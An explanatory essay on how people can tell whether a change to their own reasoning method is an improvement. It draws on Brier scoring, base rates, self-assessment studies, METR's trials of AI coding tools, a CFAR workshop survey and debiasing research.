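# What evidence justifies people in trusting changes to their own reasoning methods

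## What counts as evidence that a new way of reasoning is better?

People revise how they reason as well as what they believe. They take statistics courses, train themselves to avoid common errors of judgment, learn to forecast, or adopt a checklist for large decisions. Psychologists have run trials of such changes. Philosophers have asked what could justify a person in trusting one, given that the person has to judge the new way of reasoning with the same mind that is changing. Both are asking which kinds of evidence can support a change that nobody can prove correct.

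A reasoning method is a repeatable way of getting from information to a judgment, and a self-revision is a change that a reasoner, human or machine, makes to its own method. Suppose that Ana, a loan officer, has always judged restaurant proposals by their details, such as the menu, the street and how well the applicant answers questions. She then changes her method. She first looks up how often new restaurants close, and adjusts that estimate only as far as the details warrant. Her starting figure is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in the group to which a case belongs. She could use data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which reports that 82.5 percent of the hotels, restaurants and similar businesses that opened in March 2013 were still operating a year later, 55.3 percent after five years and 38.2 percent after ten.

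People like Ana can easily change their beliefs by learning those percentages without changing their method, which would mean starting from such percentages every time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described his own failure to do this in McKinsey Quarterly. According to the course notes *The outside view*, he was on a team writing a school textbook in Israel when he asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had fared. The colleague answered that about 40 percent had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. Moments earlier, the same man had given an estimate much like everyone else's. Everyone at the meeting now knew the base rate, but nobody reasoned from it. The team debated for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight years, and no school ever used it.

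A change of belief and a change of method need different evidence. Ana can check a belief about closures by looking in a table. Her method will produce hundreds of judgments, many of which her old habits would also have gotten right. She therefore has to compare the method's record with the one her old habits would have produced on the same applications, but she never sees that second record.

### Rules and outcomes

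Calling one method better than another assumes a normative standard, the rule or outcome against which researchers score reasoning. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of people's judgments from such a standard. Kenneth Hammond, who studied the psychology of judgment, sorted the standards into two classes, which Dunwoody (2009) summarizes in *Introduction to the special issue*. Coherence criteria come from logic or another formal model, while correspondence criteria concern accuracy about events in the world. The meanings of these labels have since drifted, and Polonioli (2015) traces some confusion to the drift in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*. "Rule-based" and "outcome-based" are plainer names for the two classes.

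An experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) shows how reasoning can be scored by a rule. People read short sketches of individuals and judged how likely each was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Under Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds before, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. A given sketch is equally strong evidence in both cases, so the odds on "engineer" should be about 5.44 times as high for people told there were 70 engineers (70/30 divided by 30/70). Both sets of people gave essentially the same answers, which the experimenters could mark wrong without knowing who was really an engineer.

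An outcome-based standard needs the facts. The usual measure for forecasts comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For every possible outcome, take the probability that the forecaster stated, subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Add these squares for each forecast, then average over all the forecasts:

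P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here f is the stated probability of outcome j on occasion i, and E is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Say Ana gives a restaurant a 0.8 chance of being open in a year and a 0.2 chance of having closed. If it is open, her score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it has closed, her score is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and a forecaster who always says fifty-fifty gets 0.50. Many later authors count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every score, but all Brier scores below are on the original scale.

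The score captures more than calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Brier scored ten real rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. A forecaster who said "30 percent" all ten times would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19, because they distinguished wet periods from dry ones. Forecasting only zeros and ones does not help a forecaster who lacks the skill to back them.

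### Why a gain on one standard may not be a gain on the other

Ana could follow the rules faithfully and forecast worse than before. A 2003 television advertisement claimed that nine out of ten restaurants fail in their first year, and many people still believe it. Luo and Stark (2014), in *Only the Bad Die Young*, checked the claim against government records of 81,000 independent full-service restaurants in the western United States over twenty years. About 17 percent failed in their first year, a slightly lower rate than for other new service businesses.

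If Ana uses her new method with the advertisement's number, she gives every restaurant a 0.9 chance of closing. If her applicants then fail at the rate that Luo and Stark found, her average Brier score is about 1.35. Had she kept giving each applicant a 5 percent chance of failure, she would have scored about 0.31, close to the 0.28 she would get by using the true base rate. Her new forecasts score more than four times worse than her old ones, even though her probabilities sum to one and she no longer neglects base rates. No test of her consistency would detect the error, because it lies in the number she put into a sound method.

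The two standards are nonetheless mathematically linked. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* that, under reasonable measures of accuracy, for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules there is at least one rule-abiding set that is more accurate whatever happens. Someone who gives rain a 0.6 chance and no rain a 0.6 chance will have a total squared error of 0.52 whether or not it rains. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 reduces the error to 0.50 in either case. But not every rule-abiding set is more accurate. The same person could also remove the inconsistency by moving to 0.9 and 0.1, which would raise the error to 1.62 on a dry day.

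Researchers have measured whether people who follow the rules of probability are more accurate, and at first they found little evidence of it. *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) reported that economists whose beliefs about a prostate cancer test were consistent had, if anything, less accurate beliefs about the risk of the cancer itself. Zhu and colleagues replied with a simulation. Their model predicted a weak positive link between consistency and accuracy, which a survey of that design (125 economists, four probabilities each) would have had about a 21 percent chance of detecting. In their own study, they asked 268 people, from poker novices to near-daily players, for the chances of various three-card combinations. They scored consistency and accuracy on separate sets of questions, because scores based on the same answers would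 correlate automatically, and found a positive link among novices, amateurs and experts.

Later work on real forecasts supports them. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) found that, in three forecasting tournaments, people who did better on a questionnaire about the rules of probability also forecast more accurately. Their scores on the questionnaire predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait measured. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a study of a one-hour test for forecasters, found that sensitivity to base rates predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

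This evidence is encouraging for Ana but indirect, because it compares different people with one another and doesn't show what happens when one person learns the rules. Zhu and colleagues suspect that mental capacity or motivation makes some people both more consistent and more accurate. If they are right, students could learn the rules in a course without forecasting any better. People can also forecast very well without having mastered the textbook rules. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave probability problems to "superforecasters," the top 2 percent of participants in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. One problem asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, given the base rate and the test's error rates. The answer is about 8 percent. As one would expect, superforecasters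 did best, but only 40 percent of them got it right, compared with 18 percent of ordinary forecasters and 11 percent of undergraduates.

Sometimes the less consistent method is better. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, a philosophy paper, gives the example of a car buyer who chooses the cheapest suitable car unless the price difference is under $1,000, in which case he chooses the safer one. Car A costs $19,000 and has four safety stars, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. The buyer prefers A to B and B to C on safety, but C to A on price. These preferences form a circle, which breaks a basic rule of rational choice. A buyer who always took the cheapest car would avoid such circles, but would pass up a much safer car to save a few dollars. Researchers disagree about how often such cases arise. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016),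 in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, go further and see little evidence that breaking the rules leaves people worse off.

A bank that lends to restaurants cares whether they close, so Ana should give outcomes more weight than quiz scores whenever she can get them. But outcomes take years to arrive, while a quiz on Bayes' rule takes ten minutes. A better quiz score gives her some reason to expect better forecasts, and the poker and tournament results support that expectation, but the score can't replace the forecasts themselves as evidence.

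### How much an observation should count

Suppose the bank is considering a course in base rates for all its loan officers. It can test the course by teaching it to some of them and comparing their later forecasts with those of a control group that did not take it. The bank should choose who takes the course at random, because if it lets people volunteer, the keen ones will sign up, and they may have been improving already.

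Researchers usually report the result of such a comparison as an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between the trained and untrained groups in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 puts the average trained officer ahead of roughly 69 percent of the untrained ones, if scores follow a bell curve. The bank will also want to know about transfer, which is whether people apply what they learned to problems, subjects or settings that were not part of the training. After the course, an officer might handle restaurants well but never think of base rates when a bakery applies. Zhu and colleagues note that expertise often carries over only between tasks that people see as similar. Retention is how much of the training effect remains after a delay.

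The likelihood ratio determines how far a good result should move Ana's opinion. It is how much more probable the result is if the change worked than if it did not. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose Ana starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that a course of this kind helps. A trial with 80 percent power will come out positive 80 percent of the time if the course helps. If the course does nothing, the trial will still come out positive 5 percent of the time by luck. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 80/5, or 16.

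Suppose that thirty out of a hundred courses help. On average, trials of those thirty would give 24 positive results, and trials of the other seventy would give 3.5. Of the 27.5 positive results, 24 belong to courses that help, so one positive trial raises Ana's confidence that the course helps from 30 percent to about 87 percent. A negative trial would have lowered it to about 8 percent.

Now suppose that instead of a trial, Ana has a colleague who took the course and says it sharpened his thinking. People are poor judges of their own improvement, so let's say graduates report this 90 percent of the time when a course has helped them and 70 percent of the time when it has not. With one graduate from each of the same hundred courses, there would be 27 favorable reports from the thirty courses that help and 49 from the seventy that don't. Since 27 of these 76 reports come from courses that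 help, Ana should raise her estimate that the course helps from 30 percent to about 36. The colleague may be sincere, but his report should change her estimate only slightly because he would probably have said the same thing if the course had not helped him.

If the reports were independent of one another, about eleven favorable ones in a row would, with these numbers, be as strong evidence as one positive trial. But graduates of one course have had the same teacher and the same pleasant week away from the office, and if the teacher's charm explains the first report, it probably explains the other ten.

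The 70 percent matters most in this example, and people tend not to ask for it. Mellers and colleagues tested whether people look for this kind of number with a game in which players had to work out whether a Red or a Blue team had sent an intercepted message, which used a certain cipher and a certain frequency. Players could open two of four logs, which showed how often each team used that cipher and that frequency. The useful choice was to look up one feature for both teams, because knowing that Red often uses the cipher doesn't help without knowing how often Blue does. Picking at random would produce a useful pair a third of the time. Undergraduates managed 32 percent, ordinary forecasters 36 and superforecasters 41, and only the superforecasters did better than chance. Ana's colleague can tell her how people feel after a course they believe has worked, but to learn how people feel after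 a course that does nothing, she would have to ask people who had taken one.

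## Can people tell for themselves that their reasoning has improved?

*Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), by the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross, reports an experiment on students who had signed up for a study-skills program. The students rated their own study skills, and Conway and Ross then randomly assigned them to the program or to a waiting list. When the program ended, the psychologists asked everyone to recall their first ratings. Students on the waiting list made no systematic error, but those who had taken the program remembered rating themselves lower than they had. They also reported more improvement and expected better grades than the students on the waiting list, but their grades were no better.

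Conway and Ross attributed this to how people remember their earlier selves. Few students can recall exactly how well they studied two months ago, so they work it out from how they study now and what they believe a course does. A student who feels average today and assumes that courses help concludes that she must have been below average before. Students on the waiting list had taken no course, so they had no reason to lower their old ratings. Ana's colleague could make the same mistake about his course in base rates. He could avoid it by writing down a rating before the course and looking it up afterwards, but his expectations could still affect how he rates himself after the course.

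People can believe they have improved because they expected to. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991), Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested commercial tapes whose makers claimed that hidden messages would improve memory or raise self-esteem. All 237 listeners wanted the benefit named on their tape's label, but the researchers had switched some of the labels, so some people who believed they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and the reverse. After a month, neither kind of tape had produced its claimed effect. Listeners' memory and self-esteem had both improved somewhat, whichever tape they had. The researchers called this a placebo effect, an improvement that comes from expecting one, although practice with the tests could also raise scores. More than a third of the listeners believed they had improved in the way the label described.

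That last figure is an estimate of how often people report a benefit from something that does not work, which is the number Ana was missing. Even if every user of a working product reported a benefit, one favorable report would have a likelihood ratio below 3, against 16 for the positive trial in the earlier example. If Ana first thought a product had a 30 percent chance of working, one report could raise her estimate to at most about 56 percent. The figure comes from tapes, and the rate for courses could be higher or lower, though a week with a good teacher probably gives people more reason to feel they have improved than a month with a tape.

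### Why people miss their own biases

After a course on biases, Ana might try to do better by looking for them in her own judgments and seeing whether they become rarer. This would work if people noticed their biases when they occurred.

Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed each of eight biases, such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students may well reason better than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, but these students still rated themselves as less biased, giving themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85. Psychologists call this tendency to see more bias in others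 than in oneself the bias blind spot.

The same 30 students did not claim to be any better than their classmates about procrastination, fear of public speaking or the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a job will take). If anything, they rated themselves slightly worse. People notice when they miss a deadline, but someone who blames a poor grade on an unfair exam doesn't notice the bias, because the exam seems unfair to them. A survey of 76 travelers at San Francisco's airport fitted this explanation. The travelers thought themselves less prone than other travelers to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, and equally prone to those that people eventually notice. But the hard-to-notice biases were also mostly the more embarrassing ones, so vanity probably plays a part too.

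Telling people about a bias does not solve the problem. Pronin and colleagues had 91 students rate themselves against other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and had to say how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24 percent of the 79 conceded that their ratings had been too flattering, while 63 percent stood by them and 13 percent thought they had been too modest. Some of these students were no doubt right about themselves, but it is unlikely that 79 out of 91 were.

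People do somewhat better at spotting bias in someone else. In a further experiment, pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence and got invented scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test was more valid than the low scorer did. Students in those pairs rated how much the scores had swayed each person's opinion, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. Most of the gap came from high scorers judging the complaints of low scorers. Ana might therefore learn more by asking a colleague to look for bias in her loan decisions than by looking for it herself, if the colleague has no stake in the answer.

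Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich extended the research to errors such as base-rate neglect, which Ana is trying to cure. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) summarizes their finding that people who did better on measures of thinking ability had larger blind spots, and that the size of the blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased people were when tested. A person's belief that she is less prone to a bias than others is therefore very weak evidence of whether she is. A shrinking blind spot wouldn't be a reliable sign of progress either, since a 2025 trial of bias training found that changes in it were uncorrelated with changes in confirmation bias.

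Mandel and colleagues found the blind spot again in two experiments with 1,057 people, but they doubt that it is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. In these studies, people typically read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people generally, and then rate the average person and themselves. The description tells them how to rate the average person but nothing about themselves in particular. If this drives the ratings, answers about other people should be more alike than answers about oneself, and they were. In the first experiment, 74 percent of respondents placed others above the midpoint of the scale, while 50 percent placed themselves there. The blind spot may be smaller in daily life than on questionnaires. Even then, self-ratings would be poor evidence, because West and his colleagues found that they did not match people's performance on the tests.

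Ana may also feel surer of her forecasts after the course, but confidence is not always a sign of accuracy. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, and experts did no better in their own field than other people did. One possible reason is that people who know of few ways for a study to go wrong have fewer reasons for doubt. This correlation compares different people, so it leaves open whether one person's confidence grows with her skill. The forecasters also overestimated, on average, the effects of the treatments under study, so someone deciding whether to pay for a course may overestimate its benefits too.

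### Feeling faster while working slower

Speed should be easier to judge than bias, since a clock can measure it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested how well people judge speed. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Using AI to write code changes how people work more than how they reason, but the programmers had to judge the change from their own experience, as Ana has to judge hers.

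In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24 percent. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI.

These programmers could tell a long task from a short one, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged the difference that AI made. A programmer does each task only once, so after two hours with AI he can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the results, checking them, or doing nothing visible. Some of them found this less tiring, which may have made the work seem shorter, though the researchers found no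 clear evidence that this explained the misjudgment.

The measured times also came from the programmers, who logged their hours for each task. They misjudged the overall effect of AI by almost 40 percentage points, but their own logs showed the error. The logs were useful because each entry covered one task they had just finished, and because the coin flips made the two sets of tasks comparable.

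The sample of sixteen people is small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent. A re-analysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, puts the probability that AI slowed people down at only 66 to 79 percent. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalizing from experts on large, familiar projects to other programmers. People sometimes underestimate how much a new tool helps them, too. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the METR result with a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which programmers finished a standard exercise 56 percent faster but estimated their gain at about 35 percent. Ana can't simply discount what people tell her if she doesn't know whether they are overestimating or underestimating.

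Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers. With AI, the ten returning programmers now needed 18 percent less time (the interval runs from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the newcomers 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and the true gain probably larger, because this time programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting jobs that would take him twenty hours by hand but two with AI. The same thing can happen to anyone who tests a new method on herself and becomes too fond of it to go back to the old one often enough for a comparison.

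In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, possibly because people use AI for tasks that were hardly worth doing before. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly toward the view that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though they may also have overcorrected or had work less suited to AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The tools had improved a great deal since the earlier trial, so most respondents may well have been right that AI helped them, but the survey can't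 establish by how much.

### A rationality workshop a year later

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit, ran four-day workshops meant to improve how people think and act. Its follow-up survey is among the more careful attempts by a provider of such training to find out whether the training works. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* reports that CFAR surveyed 196 people about a week before their workshop and contacted them again about a year later, when 135 replied. Both times, CFAR asked people to describe themselves as they were then. This avoids the error that Conway and Ross found, because nobody had to remember what they used to be like.

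The table gives the size of some of the changes, in standard deviations of the answers before the workshop.

| What the survey measured | Change (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding emotions a help rather than a hindrance | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people picked up a useful new technique | 0.34 | Yes |
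| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| A logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 | No |

Only the puzzle tested reasoning directly. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes whether Anne is married or not, but most people say that it is impossible to tell. CFAR gave the puzzle to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half after, so that nobody saw it twice. In the first group 34 percent got it right, and in the second 43 percent did. But each group had only about 60 people, and CFAR would have needed about 450 in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of nine points. The survey also included tests of three biases, but the participants showed no significant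 bias on any of them to begin with. The results therefore don't show whether the workshop improved people's reasoning.

The largest changes came on questions to which the workshop taught the right answer. For example, participants rated how regularly they thought ahead about obstacles to a project, which CFAR recommends doing. Keys acknowledges that people may have learned which answer sounds good, and puts less weight on these results. Someone who sincerely reports planning better may only have come to think more highly of planning, whereas a person who sincerely reports being happier probably is.

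The survey also had no control group. CFAR had run a small randomized trial in 2012, which found gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they can handle problems, but it chose not to run a larger one because that would have meant keeping applicants away for a year. Keys looked for other ways to rule out rival explanations. If the people who benefited least had failed to reply, the results would look too good. But late repliers had changed only slightly less than most others, and the average change stayed the same after extra reminders raised the response rate for two workshops to 88 percent. If participants had been improving anyway, those who answered after fifteen months should have changed more than those who answered after six, and they had not. These checks are sensible, but another was much weaker. People might sign up when life is going badly and then recover without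 any help. To judge whether this had happened, Keys asked five CFAR employees whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Their answers averaged close to neutral, and all five stressed that they were guessing.

Participants became more satisfied with their romantic lives, mainly because the share in a relationship rose from 58 to 67 percent. But their average age was about 27, and some people of that age will find a partner in any given year. Without a control group of similar people who did not attend, nobody can tell how much of the increase CFAR caused.

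Keys points out that even a comparison with people on a waiting list would not have been conclusive, because those people would not have learned which answers sound good. Greenwald and his colleagues could switch the labels on their tapes, but that is hard to do with a four-day workshop. CFAR could have compared its workshop with an equally enjoyable one on another subject, though this would have been expensive. The survey is fair evidence that people felt better about their lives a year later, but weak evidence that they reasoned better, since people who had spent four inspiring days learning nothing useful might have given many of the same answers.

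### What a written record can do

Ana could keep a record instead of asking herself how she feels. For each application, she writes down the probability that the restaurant will close within a year, and later adds what happened. The record will not change with her mood, and she can use it to check her calibration without comparing herself with anyone.

Ana will need many forecasts at each level of probability. Suppose she has said "80 percent" forty times and 28 of the events, or 70 percent, occurred. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 9 percent of the time by chance, so Ana shouldn't conclude much. If 140 of 200 such events had occurred, which is also 70 percent, luck would be a very poor explanation, because it would produce a result that bad less than once in a thousand tries.

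It is less clear whether such a record also improves people's reasoning. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgments in each of eleven sessions and gave them detailed feedback after each one. Their calibration improved considerably, nearly all of it after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had much the same result. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others.

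In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) tested whether feedback helps people match their confidence to their accuracy. In two experiments, 610 and 871 participants chose the larger of two urban areas and said how confident they were. Some learned after each answer whether it was right. Others also got a score that rewarded well-judged confidence, and learned after each block of questions whether they had been over- or underconfident overall. Neither group became better calibrated. People who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views were better calibrated throughout, but they did not improve more than others.

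The two papers are compatible if the amount and quality of the feedback matter. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants saw a detailed breakdown of 200 judgments at a time, and Martin and Mandel observe that the programs that have worked usually involve intensive sessions with experienced trainers. Ana, working alone with a spreadsheet, is more like the people whom feedback didn't help. She can still use her record to check whether she is overconfident, even if reading it doesn't make her less so.

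People can't tell from calibration alone whether a new forecasting method is better than their old one, because a forecaster who always states the base rate is also well calibrated. They have to compare the two methods' Brier scores.

### How many forecasts a comparison takes

Suppose the new method really does lower Ana's average Brier score by 0.04, slightly more than she gained in the earlier example by moving from a 5 percent forecast to the true base rate. Her scores on individual forecasts vary far more than that. If she gives every restaurant a 17 percent chance of closing, she scores 0.06 when one survives and 1.38 when one closes. If 17 percent do close, the standard deviation of her scores is about 0.5.

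Her most obvious plan is to compare her scores from before the change with her scores from after it. Assume that the forecasts are independent of one another, and that she wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The number of resolved forecasts she needs in each period is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0016 = 2,450

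where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Δ is the gain she hopes to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. She needs 2,450 forecasts before the change and as many after it. At three applications a week, that would take her more than thirty-one years. If the true gain were half as large, she would need four times as many.

Even after thirty-one years of forecasts, she couldn't be sure that her new method had improved her scores, because the two periods differ in other ways too. If the economy improves after she takes the course, fewer restaurants will close and her scores will probably improve as a result. She would also need more forecasts because they aren't fully independent, since a recession closes many restaurants at once.

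She can do much better by using both methods on every application. A surprising closure then hurts both scores, and most of the luck cancels out when she subtracts one from the other. How much cancels depends on ρ, the correlation between the two sets of scores:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²(1 − ρ) / Δ²

With a correlation of 0.9, she needs 245 applications. At three a week, collecting them takes about nineteen months, and the last of them will take another year to resolve. With a correlation of 0.5, she would need 1,225 applications. The correlation will be high when the two methods usually give similar forecasts, as they will if the new method only modestly adjusts the old one.

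This plan depends on Ana still being able to use her old method. She could if it were a fixed rule, such as "always say 5 percent," and she could even work out its forecasts afterward. But her old method was to form an impression of each proposal. Once she knows how often restaurants close, she can't form that impression as she used to, and if she hopes the new method will do better, she may put less care into the old one. Writing down her impression before she looks at the base rate would reduce both problems but not remove them. She could also toss a coin for each application and use only one method on it, as METR's programmers did. That would deal with the changing economy, but she would again need 2,450 forecasts for each method.

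Large differences take far fewer forecasts to detect. If Ana had relied on the television advertisement, her average score would have been worse by more than 1 point, and by the same formula for paired forecasts, about a dozen restaurants would be enough to reveal the mistake. One person keeping records can discover that a new method is much worse, that she is badly overconfident, or, with discipline and a few hundred forecasts, that one explicit rule beats another. She can't confirm by herself that a course has made her unaided judgment slightly better, which is the most that many courses could be expected to do. Fifty loan officers making three forecasts a week could collect 4,900 in about eight months, though they would need somewhat more because some officers are better forecasters than others. For most changes to how she thinks, Ana will have to rely on what happened when other people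 made them.

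## Does training against cognitive biases work, and does it last?

Psychologists who first tried to train people out of cognitive biases were partly testing how hard the biases were to remove. Fischhoff's *Debiasing* (1982) compares this work to destructive testing, in which engineers push a design past its limits to learn where they can trust it. It lists four things a trainer can do, each more demanding than the last: warn people about a bias, tell them which way it pushes their judgments, give them feedback on their own answers, and coach them at length.

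The early results were disappointing. According to *Developing expert political judgment*, training modules were often as short as 10 to 15 minutes, and some trainers dealt with only one bias. Psychologists also suspected that people learn to correct a bias when a test question reminds them of it, but otherwise go back to their old habits. For example, a restaurant owner who wants a loan won't remind Ana to look up a base rate. Many researchers turned to other remedies, such as changing people's incentives or the way they see their options.

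More recent trials of debiasing training, which is teaching meant to reduce cognitive biases, are somewhat more encouraging. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomized trials among students, with 10,941 participants. In the 41 trials they could pool for this comparison, trained students committed fewer biases than control groups, with an average effect of g = 0.26 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). This puts the average trained student ahead of about 60 percent of untrained students, compared with 50 percent if training had no effect.

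Even this modest figure may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high "risk of bias," meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort its result. They also saw some risk that researchers had left unfavorable results unpublished. The trials averaged about 200 participants. In a trial of that size with two equal groups, a difference must be at least 0.28 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.26, most such trials would fall short of significance, and the results of any that reached it would be too high. A journal that preferred significant results would therefore publish exaggerated ones, even if every researcher were honest.

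*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a commentary by two of the reviewers on their work, describes what seemed to help. Educational games did better than lectures, and overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. Teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one at a time. But confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favor existing beliefs, hardly changed. That is surprising, because several of the field's best-known successes are reports of reduced confirmation bias.

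### Few researchers wait more than two weeks

Ana would want a course to improve her judgment for years, but most researchers test people shortly after the training. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021), Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet searched for experiments that measured bias at least two weeks after training, or that tested transfer by observing what people did in a realistic new setting without telling them what was being measured. Only 12 of 52 articles qualified. All 12 measured retention, but only one also measured transfer. Eleven tested games, videos or slideshows against much the same six biases, which were chosen for their importance to intelligence analysts. None of the studies measured bias more than twelve weeks after training.

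The twelfth article, *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015), covered more biases and found less improvement. It describes training people on ten biases and testing them again four weeks later. Some participants learned definitions and remedies, while others practiced spotting the same bias in different situations. Korteling and colleagues report that the practice group improved on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as neglecting base rates, but that no single bias showed a significant lasting reduction. Yet 58 percent of those who had practiced on the statistical errors said they remembered deciding something differently because of the training, compared with 32 percent of those who had only learned about these errors. This difference is some evidence in favor of practice, but it relies on self-reports like those Ana gets from her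 colleague.

Korteling and colleagues also summarize an experiment by Rhodes and others that compared five games with two videos, one that taught people about the same biases as the games and one unrelated to bias. People who had seen the unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than they had been right after watching it. They had learned nothing about biases in between, so the improvement most likely came from practice at taking the test. The games reduced bias by more than this. But in a second experiment, none of the games had reduced bias more than the video about biases after twelve weeks.

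### A detective game

The best-known of the games is *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*. The player searches for a missing neighbor and has to clear her of a crime. This involves decisions that are prone to confirmation bias or to the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining someone's behavior by their character when circumstances explain it better. After each of the three levels, experts define the biases and give examples. Players also rate how biased they think they have been, which can reveal their blind spots. They then get feedback on their decisions, learn ways to avoid the errors, and do practice problems.

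In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues randomly assigned people to play this game, which takes about an hour, or watch a 30-minute video on the same biases, and 243 people completed the session. Everyone took a test of bias beforehand, right afterwards and, if they came back, eight weeks later. A second experiment, with 238 people, used a new game and video about three other biases: leaning too heavily on the first number one sees, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does. Its last test came after twelve weeks.

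| Training | Reduction in bias right after (d) | Reduction 8 or 12 weeks later (d) |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| First experiment, video | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Second experiment, game | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| Second experiment, video | 1.75 | 1.07 |

The effects in this table are several times larger than the pooled average, but they measure how much people changed from before the training, whereas Swaryandini and colleagues compared trained people with control groups. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so the numbers include any gains from practice with the tests. People answered different questions each time, but practice with a type of question can help even when the questions are new.

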